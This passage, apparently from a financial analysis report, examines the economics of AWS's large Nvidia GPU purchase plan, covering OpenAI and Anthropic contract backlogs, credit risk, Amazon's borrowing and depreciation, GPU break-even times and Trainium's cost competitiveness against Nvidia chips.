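$38 billion ÷ (200,000 × 7 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $3.10 per GPU-hour

That is less than a quarter of the $14.04 that AWS lists for a Blackwell Ultra. The actual price could be higher if OpenAI gets the GPUs for less than seven years, or lower if it gets more of them. Either way, list prices are a poor guide to what AWS will earn from the plan.

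### How much depends on two companies

Adding the three contracts gives a first estimate of how much of the backlog comes from OpenAI and Anthropic:

(38 + 100 + 110) ÷ 578 ≈ 43%

AWS has already delivered part of these contracts. About $10 billion had left the backlog by September, assuming the $38 billion and $110 billion contracts are spread evenly over their terms and AWS had delivered little of the third. That lowers the share to 41%, though OpenAI's latest agreement would raise it by an unknown amount. Sean calculates that Anthropic alone accounts for about 19%.

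The $364 billion can't include Anthropic's $110 billion contract, because the companies signed it after the end of March. By the same method as above, customers signed between $132 billion and $174 billion of new contracts in the second quarter, and Anthropic's would have been 63% to 83% of the total.

Other cloud companies also depend on OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the two account for roughly half of the $2 trillion combined backlog of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter highly critical of the AI industry, claims that they account for more than 70% of all AI GPU capacity and revenue. That is a different measure from backlog, and AWS's figures provide little support for the claim.

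Jassy described the backlog in October as diversified, with some justification. Without the two developers, it would still be about $330 billion, well above the $200 billion AWS had from all customers a year earlier. But the remainder presumably includes another AI developer, Meta, which has also signed new agreements with AWS.

That $330 billion also limits how much of the GPU plan customers can have already paid for or committed to. The systems alone would cost AWS roughly $257 billion to $341 billion, so contracts for their full capacity over their working lives would have to be worth at least that much. But the $330 billion has to cover storage, databases, CPUs and other companies' use of Trainium as well. AWS must be counting on customers who have yet to sign, most likely for the GPUs arriving in 2028.

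### Whether Anthropic can pay

Even if a customer can't cancel a contract, AWS can collect only what the customer is able to pay. Anthropic's obligation to AWS averages $11 billion a year, which looks manageable next to revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but AWS is one of many suppliers. According to Sean, Anthropic has signed for $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure in total, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

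Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover nearly two years of payments at that level even if it earned nothing. The risk comes later and depends on growth. Anthropic's operating loss in 2025 was more than $8 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*).

Anthropic's finances have improved a great deal since the first half of 2025, when it spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure. A year later, it spent 55% of revenue on them, according to Zinner (2026) in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. The share rose slightly to 58% in the third quarter of 2026, because those costs grew 77% from the previous quarter while revenue grew 47%.

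Anthropic's customers have promised it far less money than it has promised its suppliers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Its backlog was about $10.8 billion in June, a tenth of what it owes AWS. If a rival released a better or cheaper model, Anthropic's income could fall within weeks while its bills stayed the same.

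### The circularity objection

Amazon invests in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so some of the money they pay AWS may have come from Amazon. When Anthropic signed its contract, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more later, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Two months earlier, Amazon had agreed to put $50 billion into OpenAI, a deal that The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* calls nearly identical.

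Part of Amazon's investment in Anthropic depends on computing capacity milestones, but Anthropic blacked out the amounts of capacity in the published agreement (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

Suppose Amazon invests $5 billion in a customer that spends it all on AWS. AWS reports $5 billion of revenue and, at its third-quarter margin of 39%, about $1.9 billion of operating profit. Amazon has its $5 billion back and owns shares in the customer, but it has paid for the machines and electricity, so in effect it has swapped computing time for shares. That may be a good trade, but the revenue isn't evidence that anyone outside Amazon wanted to pay for the computing.

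The investments also raise Amazon's reported profits. Gerut (2026), in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, notes that net income of $62.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from Amazon's stake in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that the first-quarter gain was $16.8 billion before tax. These gains are largely changes in estimated value, and the estimates are uncertain. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion. The gains don't count as AWS revenue or backlog, so they have no bearing on demand for GPUs.

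One good reply to the objection is that Amazon's new investments come to at most $75 billion, or 30% of the $248 billion in contracts, so at least 70% of the money has to come from somewhere else.

People are also using the models. Ojha would worry more about the arrangement if customer demand were less obvious, and notes in *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun* that Anthropic's usage grew 80-fold in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue now exceeds its computing costs, so it could in principle pay AWS from sales. Most of those sales are recent, though, and the contract runs until 2036.

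The objection is also weaker for Nvidia GPUs than for Trainium. OpenAI agreed to the $38 billion contract three months before Amazon announced its investment, and the later contracts are mainly for Amazon's own chips.

### If a large customer stopped paying

If a customer went bankrupt in the US, it could usually abandon its contract, even one that said it couldn't cancel. AWS would keep the machines but have to claim its losses alongside the other creditors. Those losses would depend on how quickly it could find another customer, and at what price.

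A customer renting 100,000 GPUs at $3.10 an hour would pay $2.7 billion a year. If AWS needed three months to replace that customer and then had to accept 30% less rent, it would lose about $1.3 billion in the first year, nearly half the original rent, and about $0.8 billion in each later year. If the shortage of late 2026 still held, AWS could probably rent out the GPUs again within days and might charge more.

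A shortage is unlikely to coincide with a failure of this size. If OpenAI or Anthropic ran out of money, the most likely cause would be lower demand for AI than expected, and other customers would then be cutting back too. Amazon would lose revenue while its investment fell in value.

If Anthropic failed, most of the chips left idle at AWS would be Trainium. AWS would probably rent them out cheaply, which would lower the price it could charge for Nvidia GPUs. It could then cancel GPU orders, as far as its contracts with Nvidia allow.

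### GPUs for the US government

At the estimated price of a Rubin system, the 100,000 GPUs planned for classified US government work would cost around $10.8 billion. They may be part of a program Amazon announced in November 2025 to invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US agencies and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. By Nvidia's ratio, the GPUs would need about 0.28 gigawatts, well within that capacity.

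AWS plans to build this capacity for the government, but that doesn't mean agencies have ordered it. Agencies can normally end federal contracts for their own convenience, and they depend on Congress for money each year. AWS also keeps its classified data centers separate from its commercial ones, so it couldn't simply rent idle GPUs there to a start-up. These GPUs are therefore more likely to be underused than ordinary ones, but there are too few of them to affect the overall plan much.

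### What is left for smaller firms and researchers

Customers usually commit to AI capacity for at least five years, Jassy said on the July call, according to Millward. A start-up with 18 months of funding can't commit for that long, and neither can a university lab on a three-year grant. They depend on the capacity AWS keeps for on-demand rental and Capacity Blocks, and AWS doesn't publish how much that is.

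Short-term prices for older Trainium machines have risen, which suggests that buyers without long contracts are competing for too few of them. This is the best available evidence, but it is only indirect evidence of demand for Nvidia GPUs, which many researchers prefer because their software already runs on them.

At the August 2026 list price, renting 64 Blackwell Ultra GPUs for four weeks would cost a lab about $604,000:

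8 servers × $112.32 × 672 hours ≈ $604,000

At OpenAI's estimated rate of $3.10 per GPU-hour, the same work would cost about $133,000.

Small firms that only want to use a finished model are much better off, because Amazon Bedrock, which has hundreds of thousands of customers, charges for each request. Bedrock is little help to researchers who want to train a new model or study how one works inside. Amazon supports university research, including through a $110 million program announced in 2024, but that program provides Trainium chips rather than Nvidia GPUs.

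Research on the concentration of computing power mostly covers who owns the chips. Epoch AI finds that Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own more Nvidia computing power than anyone else. Ownership is an imperfect guide to access because Amazon rents out much of what it owns. A GPU in an AWS data center might serve OpenAI or a ten-person start-up. The three million GPUs will increase Amazon's share, but whether they improve smaller users' access depends on how many AWS keeps out of long-term contracts.

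## Paying for it: cash flow, borrowing and depreciation

In the twelve months to September 2026, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more on property and equipment than its operations brought in, and it has borrowed heavily to cover the gap. AWS still reports high profits, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of a server over five or six years. Whether the GPUs pay for themselves depends mostly on how much rent AWS can charge and for how many years.

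### Where the cash goes

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations produce minus what it spends on property and equipment. Amazon reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion for those twelve months and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion, which gives its spending on property and equipment, after sales and incentives:

168.3 + 42.4 = $210.7 billion

A year earlier, free cash flow was plus $14.8 billion. Operating cash flow grew by 29% over the year, but spending on property and equipment grew by 82%. Much of the decline came after June, since free cash flow for the twelve months to June was only minus $7.6 billion.

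Free cash flow excludes Amazon's investments in other companies, which were large in 2026. The table uses the cash-flow statement Amazon published with its second-quarter results.

| First half of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cash from operations | +71.4 |
| Property and equipment, after sales and incentives | −96.3 |
| Acquisitions, stakes in private companies and other | −39.8 |
| Shortfall | −64.7 |
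| New long-term debt | +67.0 |

The third line presumably includes much of what Amazon paid for its stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. The gains Amazon has recorded on Anthropic bring in no cash, so they don't help fill the gap.

If operating cash flow stays at its current level, capex of $220 billion will exceed it by about $52 billion in 2026. The gap is likely to be bigger the following year. If operating cash flow keeps growing by 29% a year, it would reach about $231 billion in 2027, but capex could be $288 billion to $371 billion, based on the earlier estimates of GPU costs. Amazon would have to cover the difference of $57 billion to $140 billion from savings, borrowing or selling investments.

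### Bonds, loans and leases

Amazon issued $92 billion of debt between January and early July 2026, more than Google, Meta or Oracle, according to Gerut (2026). The amounts below come from press reports of the individual sales and Amazon's cash-flow statements.

| Period | Where Amazon borrowed | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| March | United States | $37 billion |
| First quarter | Mainly Europe | about $16 billion |
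| Second quarter | Canada and elsewhere | about $14 billion |
| July | United States | $25 billion |

*Amazon Raises $37B From US Bond Sale That Could Hit $50B* (Transport Topics, 2026) reports the March sale. The second-quarter figure includes a record C$14 billion sale in Canada. *Amazon takes on $17.5B in new debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that sale and a $17.5 billion loan from a group of banks led by Citigroup. Amazon's accounts show $67.0 billion of new long-term debt by the end of June, and adding July's $25 billion gives exactly Gerut's total. Because the figures match without the bank loan, Amazon probably hadn't drawn it by the end of June.

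The July sale surprised investors. Gerut reported that Amazon had to offer an extra 0.18 to 0.21 percentage points of yield to sell its longest bonds. Even on the full $25 billion, an extra 0.2 points would cost only $50 million a year. Orders also exceeded the $25 billion on sale. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that they peaked near $62 billion and fell to about $41 billion when the banks reduced the yield on offer.

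Amazon told the banks selling the bonds that it didn't plan to issue more debt in 2026, Quartz (2026) reported. Amazon had $80.9 billion in cash at the end of June, some of it restricted, and could use part of that instead.

At the end of 2025, Amazon owed $68.0 billion on its bonds, according to edgar.tools' *Debt*. New borrowing, less repayments, raised its long-term debt to roughly $132 billion by June and $157 billion after the July sale. Stanciuc's total of more than $225 billion, published in June, probably also includes leases.

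At an assumed interest rate of 5%, the $92 billion would cost $4.6 billion a year in interest. AWS alone made $17.8 billion in operating income in the third quarter, so Amazon can comfortably pay this. Amazon would find it harder to keep borrowing this much every year if AWS's growth slowed.

Leases are the other large source of finance, since they let AWS use a building without paying for all of it up front. Amazon's annual report, as reproduced by edgar.tools, lists $121.8 billion in future payments on leases that had begun by the end of 2025 and another $96.4 billion on leases that Amazon had signed but that had not yet started. Both totals cover warehouses, offices and shops as well as data centers. Most of the payments on the leases that had not yet started fall due after 2030.

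TechSpot's *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, and other US tech giants are hiding $1.65 trillion* (2026) cites a Nikkei Asia estimate that five technology companies have about $3 trillion in total debt. "Hiding" is too strong a word for Amazon's future leases, since the company publishes the amount every year. But these leases don't count as debt on its balance sheet until they start, so a reader who looks only at bonds will miss a large obligation.

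### Depreciation and AWS's profits

When AWS buys a server, the cash leaves at once, but the cost reduces its profit gradually. Accountants divide the price by the number of years the company expects to use the machine, called its useful life, and charge one share each year. This charge is depreciation. For $150 billion of GPU servers, it works out as follows:

Over five years: $150 billion ÷ 5 = $30 billion a year
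Over six years: $150 billion ÷ 6 = $25 billion a year

Depreciating over six years instead of five makes annual profit $5 billion higher for the first five years and $25 billion lower in the sixth. Total cost and free cash flow are the same either way.

Amazon currently depreciates its servers and networking equipment over five to six years. It has changed this estimate three times since 2022, as Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* shows from Amazon's filings.

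| Start of | Change in useful life | Effect on that year's depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Servers from 4 to 5 years, networking from 5 to 6 | −$3.6 billion |
| 2024 | Servers from 5 to 6 years | −$3.2 billion |
| 2025 | Some servers and networking from 6 to 5 years | +$1.4 billion |

Amazon attributed the 2025 change to the faster pace of technology, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". It didn't say which equipment was affected, but that reason suggests the shorter life applies to AI servers, so five years is the safer assumption for GPUs.

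Depreciation already takes a larger share of AWS's sales, up from 15% ($4.4 billion) in the first quarter of 2025 to 19% ($7.3 billion) a year later. AWS's operating margin, the share of sales left after operating costs, fell only from 39.5% to 37.7% over the same period, so other costs must have fallen as a share of sales. The margin was 39% in both of the next two quarters, although a gain of about $600 million on energy contracts, most of it in AWS, helped the second quarter. According to VectorShift, Jassy said on the July call that AI margins were following the path that core services once took, slightly ahead of schedule.

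These margins don't yet reflect most of the recent spending. In the twelve months to June, Amazon bought $173.0 billion of property and equipment, while its depreciation and similar charges came to $75.2 billion. Depreciation starts only when equipment enters service, and is then spread over years.

Complete systems for the GPU plan would cost an estimated $257 billion to $341 billion. Depreciated over five years, they alone would add $51 billion to $68 billion a year to AWS's depreciation. The added charge would reach that level in 2029, the first full year after the last GPUs arrive. AWS's total depreciation was running at about $29 billion a year in early 2026.

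Jassy's growth forecast implies AWS revenue of about $345 billion in 2028, and the new depreciation would be 15% to 20% of that. If AWS grew by 20% a year instead of 40%, revenue would be about $253 billion and the new depreciation would be 20% to 27% of it. These figures exclude depreciation on Trainium, buildings and everything else. In the slower case, AWS would find it very hard to maintain a margin near 39%.

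### Testing the break-even claim

Jassy told investors in July that servers and networking equipment take "a little less than three years to break even" on average. He didn't define the term, but he presumably meant the point at which the cash they have brought in equals their purchase price. For a GPU, a simple version is:

break-even time = system cost per GPU ÷ (hourly price × paid hours per year − yearly running costs)

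The table shows the hourly price AWS would need to break even in exactly three years, with electricity as the only running cost. Nvidia's ratio of GPUs to gigawatts implies that a Rubin needs about 2.8 kilowatts, including cooling. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs around $2,000 a year. The table uses the same cost for a Blackwell Ultra, which probably needs less power, and twice that cost for a Rubin Ultra.

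| Generation | System cost per GPU | Price if customers pay for every hour | For 90% of hours | For 70% of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra | $55,600 | $2.34 | $2.60 | $3.35 |
| Rubin | $108,300 | $4.35 | $4.83 | $6.21 |
| Rubin Ultra | $145,800 | $6.00 | $6.67 | $8.58 |

The claim is believable for Blackwell Ultra. If OpenAI pays about $3.10 per GPU for every hour, AWS recovers the cost of each GPU in 2.2 years. At the list price of $14.04, AWS would recover the cost of a fully rented GPU in less than six months. But the $3.10 figure assumes that OpenAI's $38 billion contract covers 200,000 GPUs. If it covers 300,000, the price falls to $2.07 and breaking even takes about three and a half years.

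At $3.10 an hour, a Rubin would take 4.3 years to break even. To break even in three years, AWS would have to charge at least $4.35. Customers may well accept that price, because a Rubin does 3.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as a Blackwell Ultra. They would be paying about 60% less for the same amount of this arithmetic.

Electricity matters less than rent or utilization. Doubling the price of electricity would add about 23 cents to the hourly price required for a Rubin. Every $1,000 a year spent on staff, repairs and other running costs for each one would add 11 cents.

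Jassy's average also covers ordinary CPU servers and Trainium. Nvidia's GPUs may take longer than the average because Nvidia has a gross margin above 70%, which AWS doesn't pay on chips it designs itself.

His figure also leaves out the buildings. Foxconn's estimate of $14.6 billion per gigawatt for everything except the racks comes to about $41,000 per GPU. Adding that to the price of a Rubin system, with rent still at $4.35, would lengthen the break-even time from three years to 4.1. Jassy can reasonably treat buildings separately because AWS expects to use them for 30 years or more, but they still have to be paid for in the meantime.

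A break-even time also leaves out the cost of money. If AWS wanted an 8% annual return on its spending, a simple three-year break-even would become about 3.6 years.

### How long a GPU keeps earning

The return on a server that breaks even after three years depends on how long it keeps earning after that. The table assumes that a GPU earns a third of its cost every year, after running costs, until AWS retires it. The return is the yearly interest rate AWS would need to earn on the same money to be equally well off. It doesn't account for spending on buildings.

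| Working life | Yearly depreciation on $150 billion | Annual return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $50 billion | 0% |
| 4 years | $37.5 billion | 13% |
| 5 years | $30 billion | 20% |
| 6 years | $25 billion | 24% |

The fourth and fifth years are therefore worth far more to AWS than the sixth.

People who expect GPUs to have short useful lives point to the arrival of better chips. At the system prices above, the same computing power costs AWS about 63% less with Rubin Ultras than with Blackwell Ultras. If rents fell in the same proportion, a Blackwell Ultra that had been earning $3.10 an hour would earn about $1.16. AWS would keep it running, because electricity would cost at most 23 cents an hour. But the GPU would bring in only about $8,100 a year after electricity, which is less than its depreciation of $11,100 a year over a five-year life.

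Showing that a seven-year-old GPU is still in use would do little to settle the dispute, because the question is how much rent it earns. The most useful evidence would be a long record of what customers paid to rent the same GPU as newer ones came out, including the prices in private contracts.

Short-term prices for older Trainium machines have risen, which suggests that old chips can hold their value well during a shortage. But those prices are a weak guide to 2029 or 2030, when supply may have caught up, and Trainium chips are not Nvidia GPUs. Jassy says AWS has a good record of extending the life of its equipment. Amazon did lengthen its estimates of equipment life in 2022 and 2024, but its latest change shortened them because of AI.

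Long fixed-price contracts protect AWS from falling rents. A customer who signed at $3.10 still owes $3.10 when the market price is $1.16. But the customer then has a strong reason to ask for a better deal, and AWS may agree if it wants to win the next contract.

GPUs without long contracts are much more exposed to falling prices. If their income after running costs fell by 30% a year, AWS would have to earn 46% of the purchase price in the first year to break even in three, compared with 33% if that income held steady. Over five years, it would collect 1.27 times what it paid, compared with 1.67 times with steady income.

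### How investors have responded

*Amazon postQ* (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026) concluded that Amazon's July results strengthened the case for investing in the cloud business but drew attention to the growing cost of AI.

Amazon's shares fell after the October results. Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, put the initial fall at 5%, and D'Innocenzio later reported 7%. AWS had grown faster than analysts expected and the capex forecast for 2026 was unchanged, so neither explains the drop. Investors were worried about the cash Amazon was using, but they had other reasons to sell, so the fall can't be attributed to the GPU plan alone. Advertising grew by 12%, less than analysts had predicted, and Amazon's forecast of operating income for the holiday quarter was also below their estimates.

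Alphabet's shares had plunged earlier the same day, after the company reported slower growth and a larger cash outflow, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026). The selling spread in November. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy US share index, fell 5.5% on November 5 and closed about 12% below its October record. Reuters listed worries about financing and returns on AI spending among the causes.

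Bond buyers have been calmer than shareholders, which makes sense because bondholders just need Amazon to pay its interest and repay its debts. Its retail and cloud businesses could probably cover that even if the GPUs earned a poor return, but shareholders lose out whenever the money would have earned more elsewhere.

### Whether Amazon should be spending this much

Jassy argued on the October call that AI is a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and that Amazon can afford it, according to 鲍. Randall Hunt, the chief technology officer of Caylent, a consulting firm that works closely with AWS, called the spending "front-loaded pain" that would lead to very good returns after break-even (Haranas, 2026, *AWS $169B Run Rate, ‘Favorable’ $220B Investment And AI Enterprise Vision*). Caylent earns money when customers use AWS, and Hunt's figures for break-even times and contract lengths match Jassy's,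 so his comments support Jassy's argument but are not independent evidence for it.

In the shareholder letter Amazon published in 2026, Jassy recalls that AWS's early growth also required heavy capex and reduced free cash flow. At a planning review in 2014, a senior leader asked why Amazon was in the business. AWS now earns most of the company's operating income. So negative cash flow can come before large profits, but several of Amazon's rivals are now building on a similar scale, which could push rental prices down for all of them.

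The investor Tunguz thinks Microsoft, unlike Amazon, is hedging. Microsoft spent $35.8 billion on capex in the second quarter, compared with Amazon's $53.1 billion, and has said it can slow its spending on short-lived equipment if necessary.

That is a little unfair to Amazon, because Jassy says AWS can also hold back on servers if the demand isn't there. Foxconn estimates that racks make up 69% of the cost of a new AI data center, so AWS could in theory hold back that share of the spending on a site until late in the process. It has to commit the rest, for buildings, cooling and electrical equipment, about two years ahead.

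AWS would have less freedom than those percentages suggest. It may owe Nvidia for minimum quantities or canceled orders, and it has promised capacity to customers whose contracts run for years. If demand weakened in 2028, canceling the remaining GPUs would save AWS from buying machines it couldn't rent out, but Amazon would still have to repay its bonds and pay rent on partly empty buildings.

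## Choosing between Nvidia GPUs and Amazon's own chips

Amazon makes its own AI chips, called Trainium, yet in 2026 it roughly tripled the number of Nvidia GPUs it planned to install. It did so mainly because many customers want Nvidia's chips and Amazon has already sold nearly all the Trainium chips it can get made. In the best independent test so far, Trainium3 was a better buy for its owner than Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, but no better than Nvidia's Rubin.

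### Why AWS keeps buying from Nvidia

A cloud company has to offer the chips its customers' software runs on. Many AI developers have spent years writing programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and tuning them for Nvidia's GPUs. Jassy acknowledged in his 2026 shareholder letter that virtually all AI work so far had run on Nvidia chips, and that Amazon would "always have customers who choose to run NVIDIA". If AWS ran short of GPUs, those customers could rent them from Microsoft or Google, and might move their storage and databases there too.

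Haranas reports that in his December keynote, Garman gave three reasons customers run Nvidia GPUs on AWS: security, a steady network, and having the GPUs next to their other computing and data. These are reasons to pick AWS over another cloud, but they apply equally to Trainium, so they don't explain why a customer would choose Nvidia's chips instead.

Supply also helps explain why AWS is buying Nvidia GPUs. In February 2026, Amazon reported that customers had taken all of its Trainium2 capacity and said it expected them to commit to nearly all Trainium3 chips by mid-2026. By August, when AWS added two million GPUs to its plan, it probably had little Trainium capacity left for new customers.

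Amazon can't order as many of its own Trainium chips as it wants, because TSMC makes them and has limited capacity. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chip and AI model work, expects TSMC supply to be the main challenge for Trainium4, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). Nvidia has committed $279 billion to its suppliers, so buying its GPUs gives AWS a share of the manufacturing capacity Nvidia has reserved. During a shortage, those GPUs mostly add to the Trainium chips AWS can get.

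Trainium appeals to Amazon mainly because it avoids Nvidia's markup. At a gross margin of 70%, about $21 billion of every $30 billion spent on Nvidia systems is Nvidia's gross profit. Amazon can't save all of that, because it has to pay to design its own chips and its suppliers have margins too. But Jassy's forecast that Trainium will eventually save "tens of billions" of dollars in capex a year is plausible given how much Amazon spends. He also expects Trainium to add several percentage points to operating margin, compared with using other companies' chips for inference.

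With its own chip, Amazon also decides what to build and which customers get it first. A working alternative should help AWS negotiate with Nvidia, even if AWS never cancels a GPU order.

### Amazon's claims for Trainium

Amazon usually advertises Trainium by its price-performance, the work a customer gets for each dollar. Amazon's *AWS Trainium2 Instances Now Generally Available* (2024) contains the original price-performance claim for Trainium2. The other entries come from Amazon's February results, Jassy's letter and Garman's keynote.

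| Chip | Claim | Date of claim | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 30–40% better price-performance than AWS's H200 servers | December 2024 | 1.4 million chips delivered by February 2026 |
| Trainium2 | About 30% better than "comparable GPUs" | 2026 letter | Largely sold out |
| Trainium3 | 30–40% better price-performance than Trainium2 | 2026 letter | Nearly fully subscribed |
| Trainium4 | 10 times Trainium3's computing with 4-bit numbers (FP4) | December 2026 | In production in the second half of 2027 |

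The "comparable GPUs" are probably still H200s, which are older than any GPU in the plan. Multiplying Amazon's two claims would give Trainium3 about 1.7 to 1.8 times the price-performance of an H200. That figure doesn't measure how Trainium3 compares with the GPUs AWS is buying now.

Amazon's speed claims also need some unpacking. According to AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025), a full Trainium3 system has up to 4.4 times the performance of a Trainium2 system. But the new system contains 144 chips and the old one 64:

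4.4 × 64 ÷ 144 ≈ 2.0 times per chip

Chip counts can be misleading in the same way. With 8-bit numbers, a Trainium2 has a peak speed of 1.3 petaflops and a Rubin 17.5, so all 1.4 million Trainium2s together could do about as much arithmetic as 104,000 Rubins. More than half of the AI chips Amazon installed in the year to early 2026 were Trainium, but they supplied a much smaller share of the new computing power.

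The tenfold claim for Trainium4 replaces a sixfold target that Amazon was still giving in February. Garman said the chip was doing better than Amazon had projected. He also promised five times Trainium3's memory bandwidth, twice its memory and twice its power efficiency.

He didn't give the speed in petaflops, but it can be estimated from Trainium3's. A Trainium3 reaches 2.52 petaflops with 8-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator*. If Trainium3 is no faster with 4-bit numbers, Trainium4 would reach about 25 petaflops, and if Trainium3 is twice as fast with them, Trainium4 would reach about 50. A Rubin reaches 35, and a Rubin Ultra should reach about 70. By the same method, Trainium4's memory bandwidth would be about 24.5 terabytes per second, between Rubin's 19.2 and Rubin Ultra's 32. Trainium4 therefore looks like a competitor to Rubin that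 will arrive at about the same time as Rubin Ultra.

### What independent tests show

Amazon (2026) says it designs chips using data from real workloads rather than benchmarks. This may well be good engineering, but it gives outsiders little to check. No one seems to have independently tested the original Trainium2 claim, and outsiders can't test Trainium4 until it is available.

The best evidence on Trainium3 appeared on November 27, 2026, when the chip research firm SemiAnalysis added it to InferenceX, an open benchmark. The test replays real sessions in which an AI agent writes code. SemiAnalysis collected the first 393 sessions from its own staff, according to *AgentX InferenceXv3*. The benchmark measures how much work each system does per dollar of total cost of ownership, which covers purchase and running costs.

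Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) found in *AWS Challenger* that Trainium3 did more work per dollar than every other accelerator they tested except Vera Rubin, whether operators set up the machines for fast answers or for high volume. Trainium3 did less well on the wait before the first word of an answer, which they thought could be improved.

A rough calculation from prices and specifications gives the same ranking. According to TechSpot, SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium3 costs $20,000 to $25,000, compared with about $53,000 for one of Nvidia's earlier Blackwells. Trainium3 therefore appears to cost less than half as much, but it is only about half as fast. For Nvidia's GPUs, the table uses the whole-system prices estimated earlier.

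| Chip | Estimated price | Dense 8-bit speed (petaflops) | Price per petaflop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra | $55,600 | 5 | $11,100 |
| Trainium3 | $20,000–$25,000 | 2.52 | $7,900–$9,900 |
| Rubin | $108,300 | 17.5 | $6,200 |

The real price of Trainium3 is higher than the estimate if the estimate leaves out the rest of the system, but Amazon itself pays less than the estimate if that figure is a selling price.

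The InferenceX result deserves some caution because Amazon's chip designers taught Chen and colleagues about the architecture and helped validate their experiments. It also covers only one kind of inference, running programming agents, and the benchmark doesn't measure training performance. There seems to be no equally detailed public comparison of Trainium3 and Nvidia GPUs for training large models.

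Still, the result matters for the GPU plan because most of the GPUs AWS adds in 2027 and 2028 will probably be Rubins and Rubin Ultras. With those, AWS may be getting the better chip as well as the one customers ask for. The Blackwell Ultras are harder to justify on cost.

Amazon is also trying to close the gap in response speed. Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, describes a system that splits each request between two chips. Trainium3 reads the prompt, and a second chip with very fast built-in memory generates the answer. Amazon reports that AWS's Ergo model produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the combined system, which is in limited preview.

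### One inference job on either chip

A customer who moves from an Nvidia GPU to Trainium usually has to adapt its software first. Whether the saving on rent covers that one-off cost depends mainly on how much computing the customer does.

The H200 and Trainium2 make the best example, because AWS publishes prices for both and based its original claim on this comparison. In August 2026, AWS listed an H200 at $5.97 an hour and a Trainium2 at $2.235. Suppose a company's model processes 5,000 tokens a second on an H200 and half as many on a Trainium2. (Both speeds are illustrations, but at these prices they give Trainium2 a 34% advantage in price-performance, within the range AWS claims.)

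H200: $5.97 ÷ 18 million tokens an hour ≈ $0.332 per million
Trainium2: $2.235 ÷ 9 million tokens an hour ≈ $0.248 per million
Saving: about $0.083 per million tokens

If ten engineers who each cost $200,000 a year need three months to move the software, porting costs $500,000:

$500,000 ÷ $0.083 per million ≈ 6 trillion tokens

An H200 running all year at this speed processes about 158 billion tokens. A company that keeps 38 of them busy would recover the porting cost in a year, while one with a single eight-GPU server would need almost five years. In both cases, the company would break even once it would otherwise have spent about $2 million renting H200s.

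The result is very sensitive to how well the model runs on Trainium:

| Trainium2's throughput, relative to an H200 | Saving on rent | Tokens needed to recover $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | None | Never |
| 40% | 6% | 23.5 trillion |
| 50% | 25% | 6.0 trillion |
| 65% | 42% | 3.6 trillion |

Below about 37%, Trainium2 costs more than the H200 despite its much lower hourly price. A comparison with chips from AMD, another chipmaker, shows how much software can matter. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* found that in one test that required fast responses, Nvidia's GPUs were up to five times cheaper per token than AMD's, and that even free AMD chips wouldn't have closed the gap.

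Whether switching to Trainium saves money also depends on the yearly cost of adapting new models to it. The company with eight GPUs would save about $105,000 a year on rent, so it would gain almost nothing if that work cost $100,000 a year.

Porting is getting easier, though. Amazon has a tool that automatically converts programs written in PyTorch, the most popular AI framework, although the converted code may not be perfectly efficient. In 2026 it open-sourced TorchNeuron, software for running PyTorch code on Trainium, according to 鲍. A second tool gives customers such as Anthropic and OpenAI detailed control over the chip. It makes sense for them to spend heavily on engineers because even a 5% improvement is worth a lot at their scale.

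Reactor, an AI infrastructure start-up, began porting a model to Amazon's chips in March 2026 and had it running within a couple of months, with help from a few Amazon employees and many AI agents. However, TechSpot reports that Reactor still does most of its work on Nvidia hardware.

The same calculation can't be completed for the newer chips because the August price list didn't include Trainium3. On paper, a Trainium3 is half as fast as a Blackwell Ultra, which rents for $14.04 an hour, so AWS would have to charge less than about $7 an hour for a Trainium3 to offer more computing per dollar.

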